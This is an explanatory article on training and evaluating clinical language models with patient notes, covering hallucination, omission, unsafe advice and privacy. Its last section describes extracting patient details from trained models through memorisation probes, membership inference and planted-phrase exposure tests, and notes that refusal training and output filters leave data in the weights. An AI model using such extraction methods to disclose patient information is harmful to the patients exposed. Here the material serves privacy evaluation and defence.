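# Aligning clinical language models with patient records under health privacy law

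## Clinical notes, language models and the two harms to be weighed

A clinical language model is a program that produces medical text, such as a draft of a visit note, a summary of a long record, or an answer to a doctor's question about treatment. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical advice from AI, cites a figure that about two-thirds of American physicians use language models. Developers build these models mostly from public text, which contains little of what clinicians write about their patients. Hospitals hold a great deal of this writing, and many hospitals and developers want to use it, hoping that a model adapted to real records will make up less information and give safer advice.

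Those records are confidential. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits their use in the United States, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does so in the European Union. The United Kingdom has closely related law, and hospitals add their own rules. Patients can be harmed in two ways. The model's output may be wrong or incomplete, or the model and the systems around it may reveal private information.

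### What a health record holds

An electronic health record is the digital file that a hospital or practice keeps on a patient. The US government primer *Electronic Health Records* lists billing data, vital signs, diagnoses, medications, allergies, laboratory results, radiology images and progress notes among the contents of these records. Much of this is structured data, meaning codes, numbers or dates in fixed fields, which a computer can count and compare. A clinical note is free text that a clinician writes about a patient, such as a progress note during a hospital stay or a discharge summary at the end.

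Take an invented patient, Maria Keller, who has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. She takes warfarin, which slows clotting and so lowers that risk, at the price of easier bleeding. On 12 March her doctor writes:

> Maria Keller, 71, retired church organist. Atrial fibrillation. Stopped warfarin 3 March after stomach bleed. Restarted 10 March at 3 mg daily, down from 5 mg. No further bleeding. Allergies: penicillin (rash). Repeat clotting test in one week.

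The coded part of Keller's record might contain a diagnosis code for the heart condition, another for the bleed, and two warfarin prescriptions at different doses. A computer could detect the dose change from these. The note adds the reason for the change, the seven days without the drug, and a negation ("no further bleeding") that most coding systems have no obvious place to record.

Such detail can change estimates of how long patients stay on a drug. *Auditable large language model curation of clinical notes refines glucagon-like peptide-1 initiation* (Varma, Murugadoss and colleagues, 2026) followed 69,976 US patients who had started the weight-loss drugs semaglutide or tirzepatide. After 18 months, 55.4% of the semaglutide patients were still taking it according to prescription records, compared with 42.3% according to the notes. The notes also gave reasons for stopping, chiefly insurance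 and cost, pauses around surgery, and stomach or bowel side effects. Some of the difference comes from the counting rules, since the researchers credited each filled prescription with 60 days' supply and then allowed a long period without a new record before counting a patient as having stopped. The language model they used to extract medication status from the notes was right in 88.2% of the passages that physicians checked. The researchers work for nference, a health-data company. Still, a 2021 study of an older drug, *Reasons for discontinuing insulin and factors associated with insulin discontinuation*, similarly found that most of the reasons for stopping were in narrative notes and few were in structured fields.

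Diagnoses are also missing from the coded part of the record. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* cites an audit at University College London Hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, which found that inpatients' problem lists, the structured summaries of their conditions, included only 62% of their diagnoses.

Clinical notes can still be incomplete or wrong. The popular claim that 80% of health-record data is unstructured rests on business data, according to *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity*. *Can dental EHR data support a learning health system?* reports that in dental records from two sites, coded and narrative diagnoses each matched an expert standard only about half the time. The narrative diagnoses were slightly more accurate, but the difference was clear at one site and borderline at the other.

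### Copied and templated text

The penicillin entry in Keller's note is out of date. Suppose an allergy clinic tested her two years ago and found no allergy, but clinicians started each new note by copying the last one, so the old entry remained. Copying text from an earlier note into a new one is called copy-forward.

Duplicated text is very common in medical records. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined 104 million notes on adult patients at Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, from 2015 to 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it fell within a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. They found that 50.1% of all words were duplicates, and that the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 notes to 54.2% in 2020 notes. The method misses paraphrase,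 so the true figure is probably higher. It also counts templates, the blocks of standard wording that many clinicians share, which may account for some of the apparent copying between authors. An earlier study of more than 26,000 physician notes, cited in *It's time to change our documentation philosophy*, found that doctors had typed only 18% of the text, copied 46% from elsewhere in the record and imported 35% from other sections.

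Clinicians have reasons to copy text from earlier notes. For years US reimbursement favoured longer notes, and the software makes them easy to produce. Steinkamp and colleagues put more weight on the design of the record, which requires a new document for every encounter, so copying is the main way to keep lasting facts in view. They warn that a simple ban on copying would scatter information across even more notes.

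Copying notes forward also copies their errors. Once Keller's mistaken allergy is in thirty notes, correcting one leaves the error in twenty-nine. Repetition also increases the privacy risk, because language models are more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) identifies copy-forward as a reason for particular concern about models trained on notes. AI may be changing the habit. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that emergency notes written with tools that draft from the bedside conversation contained less copied-forward text, but the researchers did not check whether those notes were accurate.

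### How developers build and adapt a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Barberá (2025) describes the usual training stages in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, a report for the board of EU data protection authorities. In pretraining, developers split a huge amount of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, a formula measures how far the prediction was from the actual token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This cycle repeats thousands or millions of times. After "restarted warfarin at a lower", a model trained this way will give a high probability to "dose". The procedure doesn't check whether the sentence is true of a given patient, which is one reason fluent output can be false.

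Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as hospital notes paired with the discharge summaries doctors wrote from them. Developers can update all of the model's weights, or keep them fixed and train a small set of added weights called a LoRA adapter.

Preference training uses pairs of answers. A clinician might see two summaries of Keller's note and prefer the one that mentions the bleed to the one that omits it. Training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Developers commonly train a second model to predict how the judge would score an answer, then use it to steer the language model. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the pairs.

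Retrieval supplies a model with information without changing its weights. When a user asks a question, software searches a patient's record or a library of guidelines and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, the text from which the model produces its answer. For a question about Keller's warfarin, the software would find the note of 12 March and add it to the prompt. The note would affect that one answer, whereas text used in training can affect every later user's answers, and no one can simply look up a note in the weights and delete it.

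### Four points of contact

A patient's record can touch a model at four points.

- Training puts records into the process that sets the weights. Two risks follow. One is memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce text or facts from particular training records. The other is membership inference, a test of whether a given person's record was in the training data, which can be revealing in itself if the data came from, say, an HIV clinic.
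- Evaluation uses real cases to check a model before anyone relies on it. The weights stay as they are, but the cases pass through the test system and before the people who grade the answers.
- The live prompt carries part of a record to the model for a task at hand. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, that text leaves the hospital's own systems.
- Stored logs keep prompts and outputs for monitoring and repair. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists logs that hold sensitive text beyond the authorised period among the practical privacy failures. Barberá adds that a provider may include logged exchanges in a later training set, which takes the record back to the first point.

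Surveys often divide the subject into broader stages. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in health-care language models, divides it into data preparation, fine-tuning and use. Evaluation and logs deserve separate attention because a hospital can protect patient notes carefully during training and then expose the same notes through evaluation or logs.

Published studies more often run existing language models on patient records than train models on them, though training attracts much of the worry. *Considerations for Patient Privacy of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 464 studies that had applied language models to non-public patient data. In 76.7% of them, researchers did no training and used the records as prompts or test cases for existing models. Among the reviewed studies, 38.4% mentioned no privacy technique and 40.5% did not disclose where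 the model ran. The hospitals may still have had protections in place, but outsiders cannot tell from these articles.

### Hallucination, omission and unsafe advice

A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that the patient's record or medical knowledge does not support. A summary of Keller's note that reported "clotting test normal on 10 March" would contain one, because the note gives no such result. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a real case from Taiwan, where the model in a nursing handover tool sometimes produced an average body temperature that appeared nowhere in the source record. The developers tightened the prompt and required nurses to check every note, but they still judged the remaining risk unacceptable and went back to displaying the vital signs directly.

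An omission is a clinically important fact in the record that the output leaves out. For example, "Takes warfarin 3 mg daily for atrial fibrillation" is true of Keller but omits the bleed. Omissions are harder to spot than inventions because there is no false sentence to notice. According to *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, a missing contraindication can do as much harm as a made-up fact.

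Unsafe advice is a recommendation that could harm the patient who follows it, whether or not it contains a hallucination. For example, Keller bled while taking 5 mg a day, so a model that suggested returning her to that dose would have given unsafe advice even if it had said nothing false about her.

The copied penicillin allergy does not fit neatly into any of these. A summary that repeats it is faithful to the note but still wrong, and making summaries more faithful cannot correct errors in the record itself.

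Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had a language model write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations, and recruited 50 doctors to check them sentence by sentence. Hallucinations appeared in 1.47% of the note sentences, and 3.45% of the transcript sentences were wrongly left out of the notes. The doctors called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change diagnosis or treatment. They found 84 major hallucinations, about one for every five notes, and 286 major omissions, nearly two for every three notes. About 30% of the hallucinations were errors of negation, the kind that could turn Keller's "no further bleeding" into its opposite. Human notes are a poor gold standard, since earlier studies cited in the paper found that they contain one error and four omissions each on average.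 In one comparison, rewording the prompt cut major omissions across 25 notes from 24 to 10, without any training on patient records.

Wu and colleagues tested the advice that AI systems gave on real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for help. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the system, recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which in this study means actions that a system failed to recommend, such as a necessary test, rather than facts missing from a summary.

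### Disclosure, and why the two harms pull against each other

Disclosure happens when information about a patient reaches someone who should not have it. Ronaghi and colleagues list consequences that range from discrimination in insurance and employment to violence by people the patient knows. Removing the patient's name does not always prevent disclosure. Keller's town may have only one retired church organist of 71 who had a stomach bleed in March, and a neighbour who recognises her from those details in the note also learns the rest of its contents.

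The details that identify a patient are often the ones a model needs to answer safely. Software that blanks out the dates in Keller's note makes her harder to trace, but it also erases the week without warfarin, so a model asked about that week must leave it out or invent it. Sending the whole record with every question makes an omission less likely but puts far more of Keller's history into prompts and logs. Hospitals can instead train on synthetic notes, which a model writes to resemble real ones without describing any actual patient, but these may not reproduce a rare sequence of events like hers. In federated tuning, several hospitals fine-tune one model together while each keeps its records on site, but the model updates they share are still derived from the notes.

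Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict between usefulness and privacy in *MedPriv-Bench*. They planted sensitive details in published case reports, wrote questions that a model could answer better by using those details, and scored the answers for usefulness (out of 5) and leakage (how often an answer revealed the planted details). An unprotected medical model, Med42, scored 3.87 for usefulness with 72.8% leakage. Adding random noise to its choice of each word cut leakage to 20.5%, but also cut usefulness to 3.03. Fine-tuning gave better results than the unprotected model on both measures, with usefulness at 4.25 and leakage at 38.9%, so reducing leakage need not reduce usefulness. However, the fine-tuned model had trained on examples from the same benchmark, with sample answers written to balance the two goals, and it may do less well on real hospital notes.

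The benchmark also counts a planted detail as leaked no matter who reads the answer. In the paper's example, a patient who needs refrigerated injections is living in a car. The answer that mentions this counts as a leak. The private version omits it and advises "proper medication storage", which is of little use to the doctor planning the discharge. That doctor needs the missing fact, although including it would be a disclosure to almost anyone else.

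## How patient notes are used to reduce hallucination and unsafe advice

Developers use patient notes in five ways. They pretrain models on the raw text, fine-tune them on summaries that doctors wrote, train them on clinicians' choices between drafts, check drafts claim by claim against the record, and test finished systems on real cases. Notes help a model predict what will happen to a patient, and checking software needs them to distinguish true statements from invented ones. Evidence is mixed on whether training on notes makes a model's writing more accurate, and the simplest method, training the model to imitate what doctors wrote, can increase hallucination.

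### Pretraining on notes

In continued pretraining, developers take an existing model and carry on training it to predict the next token, this time on clinical notes. They can also start with an untrained model and mix notes with web text. Either way, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the same quantity:

> loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it, given the tokens before it. The loss is high when the model gave the real text a low probability. This training needs no labeled data. Developers hope the model will learn abbreviations, usual doses and how illnesses usually progress, and so misread fewer notes like Keller's.

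NYU Langone, a hospital group in New York, was early to pretrain a model on its own notes. The developers trained NYUTron (2023) on 7.2 million inpatient notes from 387,144 patients, then fine-tuned it to predict outcomes such as readmission within 30 days. According to NYU Langone's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System*, NYUTron predicted readmission better than six physicians. Its performance dropped between the group's Manhattan and Brooklyn hospitals, which serve different patients, but the team made up the loss with more fine-tuning.

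The successor is Lang1, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion weights from scratch on 80 billion tokens of hospital notes and 627 billion tokens of web text. They then tested how well the models predicted five outcomes: readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, burden of chronic illness, and whether an insurer would refuse to pay. They measured AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model ranks a patient who had the outcome above one who did not, so guessing scores 50%.

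Scores on these tasks stayed near or below chance throughout pretraining, even as the models got better at reading-comprehension questions. The gains came from fine-tuning on labelled notes, such as a discharge note paired with whether the patient was readmitted. After fine-tuning, the Lang1 model with 1 billion weights beat the best general model used without fine-tuning by 1.66 to 23.66 points, depending on the task, though some of the general models were hundreds of times larger. It also beat fine-tuned general models, one of them with 70 billion weights, by 3.64 to 6.75 points. Pretraining made the fine-tuning work better, adding about 7 points on readmission even with all the labelled data. The computing time for the 1-billion model cost about $180,000, which a large hospital group can afford.

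Jiang and colleagues show that notes contain useful information that general models lack. However, all five tasks have fixed answers that the hospital can look up later, and the researchers did not measure whether Lang1 writes true sentences or gives safe advice. A model that ranks patients well by risk could still invent a clotting test for Keller.

### Fine-tuning on doctors' summaries

When developers fine-tune a model on hospital notes paired with doctors' summaries, they use the same loss as before but usually count only the summary's tokens. The model should learn what to include in a summary and how to phrase it.

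Doctors know things the notes do not contain. Suppose Keller's doctor decides to add a tablet that protects the stomach, and records this only in her discharge summary. The summary is correct, but the training pair now has a drug in the output that does not appear in the input, and training still makes the model more likely to produce it. The model may then add the same tablet to the summary of another patient who was never prescribed it.

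Doctors' discharge summaries often contain facts that don't appear to be supported by the earlier notes. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split the summaries of 200 hospital admissions into 33,522 separate facts and used a language model to look for each one in the earlier notes. It found support for only 18.8% of them, compared with about 65% of the facts in summaries that two AI models wrote from the same notes. Some of the gap arises because the records come from MIMIC-III, a public database drawn from a Boston hospital, which lacks notes from ordinary wards and outpatient clinics that the doctors could read (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, *VeriFact*, 2025). A hospital training a model on its complete records would probably find more support, but those records would still lack whatever doctors learned in conversation and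 never recorded in the notes.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested whether removing or replacing unsupported statements in training data reduces hallucination. Two final-year medical students reviewed 100 doctor-written patient summaries and marked 286 items that the accompanying account of the hospital stay did not support. The researchers removed or replaced these items, then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion weights, on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. On 20 new cases, the model trained on the original summaries averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary, and the one trained on the cleaned summaries averaged 1.55. The number of missing key facts hardly changed (3.77 against 3.73), so the improvement did not come from omitting more of them.

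The experiment did not test Llama 2 without fine-tuning, so it cannot show whether fine-tuning on even the cleaned summaries was better than none. GPT-4, a stronger general model, averaged 0.45 hallucinations and 0.82 missing facts without any examples. Cleaning is also slow, taking annotators 12 to 18 minutes per summary. On the doctors' summaries, the annotators independently agreed on only about half of the items they marked.

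*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) later supplied the missing comparison between prompting and fine-tuning. It used the same task and annotation rules with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion weights. Clinicians who did not know which model had written each summary counted 29 hallucinations in the prompted model's summaries and 57 after it was fine-tuned on doctors' summaries. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8. The fine-tuned model's summaries also scored higher for fluency, which could make the errors harder to notice.

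### Training on preferences and edits

Clinicians produce pairs for preference training whenever they correct an AI draft: the draft is the rejected version and the corrected text is the preferred one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method introduced earlier that needs no separate scoring model, uses this loss, which *MentalHospital* (2026), a paper on evaluating psychiatric consultations, sets out in standard form:

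> loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

The source note is x, the preferred text is y⁺ and the rejected text is y⁻. π is the probability that the model in training gives to a text, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that sets how much a given change counts. The algorithm averages the loss over all pairs.

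Keller's note has two summaries. The AI draft is "Takes warfarin 3 mg daily for atrial fibrillation." Her doctor changes it to "Takes warfarin 3 mg daily for atrial fibrillation, restarted 10 March after a stomach bleed on 5 mg." Suppose the model starts by giving the draft a log probability of −18 and the edited version −22. The model hasn't changed yet, so both ratios are 1, their logs are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the draft has fallen to −19 and the edited version has risen to −20. The log ratio is now +2 for the preferred text and −1 for the rejected text, a difference of 3. With β at 0.1, σ(0.3) is 0.574 and the loss drops to 0.554. The draft is still more likely, by a factor of about 3 instead of 55, and further training would narrow the gap.

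The formula does not measure whether a sentence is true. If the doctor had added "her sister will drive her to the clinic", a fact learned in conversation, training would have raised the probability of that sentence just the same. The stomach tablet example has this problem, and so do real edits. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinicians' edits to clinical documents, reports that training directly on the edited versions could lead a model to generate content with no basis in its source. The researchers sorted the edits by type and kept those they judged a model could learn from. This filtering was crucial to improving the model without making its behaviour worse. In Keller's case, such a filter should keep the edit about the bleed, which is in the note, and drop the sentence about the sister.

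Software can make the preference pairs instead. Seethakantha and colleagues used a detector to flag unsupported statements in a summary and had the model revise them. They then trained the model with DPO, using the revision as the preferred text and the first attempt as the rejected one. The table gives clinicians' counts and ratings for the main methods.

| Model and method | Hallucinations | Consistency with source (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
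|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompting only | 29 | 4.08 | 3.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on doctors' summaries | 57 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, revising its drafts with a detector | 22 | 4.13 | 3.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO on detector-made pairs | 15 | 4.40 | 3.90 |
| GPT-5, prompting only | 36 | 3.55 | 4.08 |

DPO roughly halved hallucinations compared with prompting, and a small model that a hospital could run on its own computers ended up with fewer than GPT-5. However, DPO did not reduce the number of statements that contradicted the source, which stayed at 8 and made up more than half of the remaining errors. The gain also depended on the starting model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama went from 26 hallucinations to 13, but Google's small Gemma 3 model only went from 15 to 13.

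Preference training may reduce omissions as well. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) applied DPO to nursing notes on heart failure, using reference notes made with GPT and expert input. Before training, the model invented findings such as subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin). After training, most of the invented material was gone, and the model included details it had previously left out.

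### Checking each claim against the record

Clinicians cannot mark every draft by hand, so researchers have built software to compare drafts with the record. In VeriFact, built by Chung and colleagues, a language model splits a draft into short statements and the patient's notes into facts. For each statement, the software retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts, with the date and type of the note each came from. The language model then labels the statement as supported, not supported, or not addressed by the record.

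To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians judging each statement. On AI-written summaries, VeriFact's best settings matched the clinicians' final verdict on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Individual clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. These averages are high partly because most statements were plainly supported. When at least one clinician had marked a single claim as not supported, agreement among the three fell to 34%. Clinicians' judgments are therefore a less reliable standard for the kind of claims a hallucination checker is meant to find.

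VeriFact cannot detect omissions, because it checks only what the draft contains. It also treats the record as true, so it would accept Keller's outdated penicillin allergy, probably with thirty copied notes as evidence. It was less accurate on summaries written by doctors, which contain information from outside the notes. On these, agreement on single claims was 79.2% even with the two negative labels merged. Chung and colleagues expect a similar drop in accuracy when a doctor edits an AI draft.

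A hospital can use such a checker to send doubtful drafts back for revision. Developers can also turn its verdicts into a reward for training. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes a method that scores a generated note on precision, the share of its claims that are correct, and recall, the share of the expected claims that it includes. These are combined into an F1 score, which equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A note with an F1 score below 0.6 receives no reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several notes from the same input and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

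Suppose a good summary of Keller's note should contain five facts. One draft makes four claims: three of those facts and an invented clotting result. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67, so it earns a reward despite the invention. A draft with two correct claims out of four has an F1 of 0.44 and earns no reward. Including recall discourages the model from avoiding errors by writing very little. But a plain count gives every fact the same weight, so leaving out the bleed lowers the score no more than leaving out the date of the next test.

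Even an inaccurate hallucination checker can be useful for training. Hegselmann and colleagues tested MedCAT, software that recognises medical terms, by having it flag any term that appeared in a summary but not in its source. In AI-written summaries, it caught about 20% of the hallucinations, and only 3.4% of its flags were correct. In Seethakantha and colleagues' experiment, however, Llama 3.1 reached its lowest hallucination count, 15, after training on pairs made with MedCAT. A weak signal may be enough to change a model's behaviour when it is spread across many pairs, but it would be of little use for deciding whether a particular summary is safe to send.

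### Testing advice on real patients

Developers also have to test a system's recommendations on real cases. A study in England's National Health Service (NHS) gives an unusually detailed account of what can go wrong. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave patients' records to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to find medication problems and recommend what to do. The records contained only coded data, with no free-text notes. The researchers drew the sample from a regional database of 2.1 million adults and deliberately included many complicated patients. After they dropped cases with poor data, an experienced clinician judged the model's answers for the remaining 277.

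The clinician found that 206 of the 277 patients had a problem that needed action. The model raised a concern about all 206, and correctly raised none about 59 of the other 71. But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 of the 206, and recommended the right action for only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly raised no concern about, its answer was entirely right for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

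The researchers found 178 failures and sorted them by cause:

- Overconfidence (51). The model acted when it should have asked for more information. One patient was taking methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, together with a painkiller that interacts with it. The model advised withholding the methotrexate without consulting the specialist, which risked a relapse of a serious illness.
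- Guidelines applied without regard to the patient (49). A frail 80-year-old woman had come off four heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all of them.
- Misunderstanding of how British care works (30). A patient took ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as one 2.5 mg and one 1.25 mg tablet, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model treated the second prescription as a mistake and advised stopping it.
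- Factual errors (25). In three separate cases the model was wrong about the contents of Monomil XL, a heart medicine.
- A sound aim with an unsafe route (23). The model told a patient to stop amitriptyline at once, when the dose should come down gradually.

Missing knowledge explains only part of this. The researchers had told the model that duplicate prescriptions are a common way to reach a dose, and had instructed it to consider whether a patient was near the end of life. They also instructed it to act decisively, which may have encouraged the overconfidence.

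The researchers estimated that, if someone had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. The one failure that could have caused severe harm was advice to stop verapamil, which was controlling a patient's heart rate.

These figures probably overstate the model's performance. A single clinician reviewed the cases and could see the model's answers, which makes agreement more likely. When the researchers reran the model on patients it had first judged safe, it judged them safe again only 62.9% of the time.

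Free-text notes might have prevented some of these failures. A note could explain why the 80-year-old's doctors stopped her drugs, and a model could read it during the review without being trained on it. Fixing the Monomil errors requires a reliable drug dictionary instead. Training might teach a model British prescribing habits, which public sources rarely describe, but Normand and colleagues did not test that.

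### The case against training on notes

One objection is that fine-tuning can teach a model to make things up. In 2024 Gekhman and colleagues reported, from question-answering experiments outside medicine, that models fine-tuned on facts new to them learned those facts slowly and then gave more false answers to other questions. Clinical notes are full of facts that are new to any model. This could explain the doubling of hallucinations that Seethakantha and colleagues found, but their result fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the doctors' summaries contained statements the source did not support. Either way, the objection applies most strongly to training a model to imitate clinical text as written. Training on cleaned summaries, filtered edits or detector-made pairs gave better results, although all three start from the same kind of text.

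Notes also contain errors, and an error copied from note to note, such as Keller's allergy, gives a model many chances to learn it. To keep it out of the training data, someone has to find the later entry that corrects the earlier ones. Notes can also lead a model to give poor advice when they record a treatment without its result. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) reviewed the training data of recent medical models and found that many had trained on patient data, but only small models built on sequences of coded events had trained on treatments together with their results. Keller's note records her doctor's decision to restart warfarin at 3 mg. Only later records would show whether that was a good decision, if they show it at all, and a model trained on the note alone learns to copy it.

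The most practical objection is that general models may already be good enough. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models with 345 million weights substantially outperformed much larger general models that relied on prompting. More recent results often favour general models. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) found that they tended to beat medical models of similar scale, particularly at answering questions. In the NHS study, OpenAI's general model with 20 billion weights scored 0.334 on an automated measure of review quality, while MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion, scored 0.239. Medical training had still helped, since the ordinary version of the same Gemma model scored 0.196, but using a better general model raised the score more. In a live trial covering 39,849 clinic visits in Nairobi, which Normand and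 colleagues cite, clinicians with access to a tool based on GPT-4o, a general model, made 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it.

Defenders of training on records can point to prediction, where it still gives an advantage. In *Reinforcement Learning over Patient Trajectories for Clinical Reasoning in EHR Foundation Models*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 9 million weights on coded hospital events. It reached an AUROC of 0.75 for readmission within 30 days, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 0.69 at best. A conventional statistical method using counts of events in each record also beat Gemini, scoring 0.72. Imitation was harmful here too: fine-tuning the small model to reproduce what had happened to patients lowered its score from 0.74 to 0.66, whereas rewarding it for correct predictions raised it.

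Whether training on local records is worthwhile depends on the task and on which models a hospital can use. It is worthwhile for forecasting events such as readmission. For summarising a record included in the prompt, other methods need to outperform a strong general model with a good prompt. The comparisons above include nothing more recent than GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. A hospital that must keep everything on its own computers may be limited to a smaller model, and preference training on detector-made pairs can help in that case. It roughly halved hallucinations in both Llama models, though it made little difference to Gemma. None of these studies shows that training on notes makes recommendations safer.

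### What these uses need from a note

Several features of patient notes matter for nearly all of this work and are easily lost when a hospital processes its records to protect privacy.

A model trained to write discharge summaries should be given only what was in the record before discharge, or it will learn to rely on information it won't have in practice. It also needs the dates of notes to tell a current problem from an old one. Some of the NHS failures came from acting on old information without checking that it still applied.

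Rare details matter because the models do worst on unusual patients. In the NHS study, the average score fell from 0.83 for patients on at most four medicines to 0.65 for those on fifteen or more. A data set that keeps typical cases but drops unusual combinations of details would leave out the examples most relevant to safety.

Checkers and cleaned summaries both depend on tracing claims to their source. De-identification can prevent this by removing details. Chung and colleagues found that de-identification markers in MIMIC-III obscured the meaning of some passages, which led to badly extracted claims and wrong labels.

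Clinicians' corrections are useful only if the hospital keeps the AI draft, the edited version and the notes the draft was based on, because the signed note alone does not show what the doctor changed. A hospital that wants to learn from edits therefore has to store more copies of the same patient's details, including drafts it might otherwise have deleted.

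## What a model trained on notes can reveal

Anyone with access to a model trained on patient notes, or to a copy of its weights, may be able to extract details about the patients. In one 2026 test, the details on an appointment reminder were usually enough to make a model reproduce passages from a patient's notes, and sometimes to make it reveal that the patient had had an abortion or had HIV. Other tests have extracted much less. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, or can filter its output, but neither removes the information from the weights. Methods for removing it are not yet reliable.

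### Three kinds of leak and how researchers measure them

Suppose a hospital trains a model on Keller's note of 12 March. The model might later write "Stopped warfarin 3 March after stomach bleed", copying the note exactly, which is verbatim memorisation. Or it might write that Keller had a gastrointestinal haemorrhage while taking a blood thinner, which discloses the same event in other words. Someone who already has the note might also be able to tell from the model's behaviour that the model was trained on it, which is membership inference.

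To measure verbatim memorisation, researchers prompt the model with part of a training document, or with facts about a patient, and look for long runs of tokens that match the original, commonly at least 30 in a row (about 20 words). Exact matching misses close paraphrases. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that looser measures, which score similar wording or meaning, flagged up to twice as many possible cases.

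A model can also retain a secret that it never happens to write. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, use a measure called exposure for this. Researchers plant an invented phrase in the training data, then rank it against similar phrases that were not there, according to how likely the model finds each one:

> exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted phrase)

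With 1,024 candidates, a planted phrase has an exposure of 10 if it ranks first, 1 if it ranks 512th, and 0 if it ranks last.

A model can disclose a diagnosis without repeating the note's wording, so a person or another model has to check whether the output attributes the diagnosis to the patient. Researchers also have to rule out guessing, because a patient's age and sex alone make some diagnoses more likely. They can do this by running the same test on similar patients whose notes were not in the training data.

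Membership inference tests whether a note was in the training data, usually by measuring the model's loss on that note. A model tends to give a higher probability to text it has trained on, so an unusually low loss suggests that it trained on the note. Researchers report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a note from the training data above one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Since an average can hide a few very exposed patients, they also report how many training notes the test finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of the others.

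### Why copied notes are riskier

Repeated text adds risk even when the copies are not identical. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted invented passages of 100 tokens into books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. A membership test scored 0.59 when a passage appeared once and 0.90 when it appeared in ten identical copies. Changing four tokens in every copy but one lowered the score only to 0.87, and changing 32 tokens lowered it to 0.68.

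When a clinician copies an earlier note forward and updates a date or a dose, the result is a near-duplicate. Developers often remove duplicates before training, but much of their software deletes only exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, so a few small edits spread through a note can keep the copy in the training data.

### A test on family-medicine notes

Ronaghi and colleagues tested what different people could extract from a model trained on identifiable notes. They continued the pretraining of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at 192 family practices across the United States. The notes contained about a billion tokens, and the model trained on them three times. The researchers included only patients whose notes showed at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD),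 abortion and HIV.

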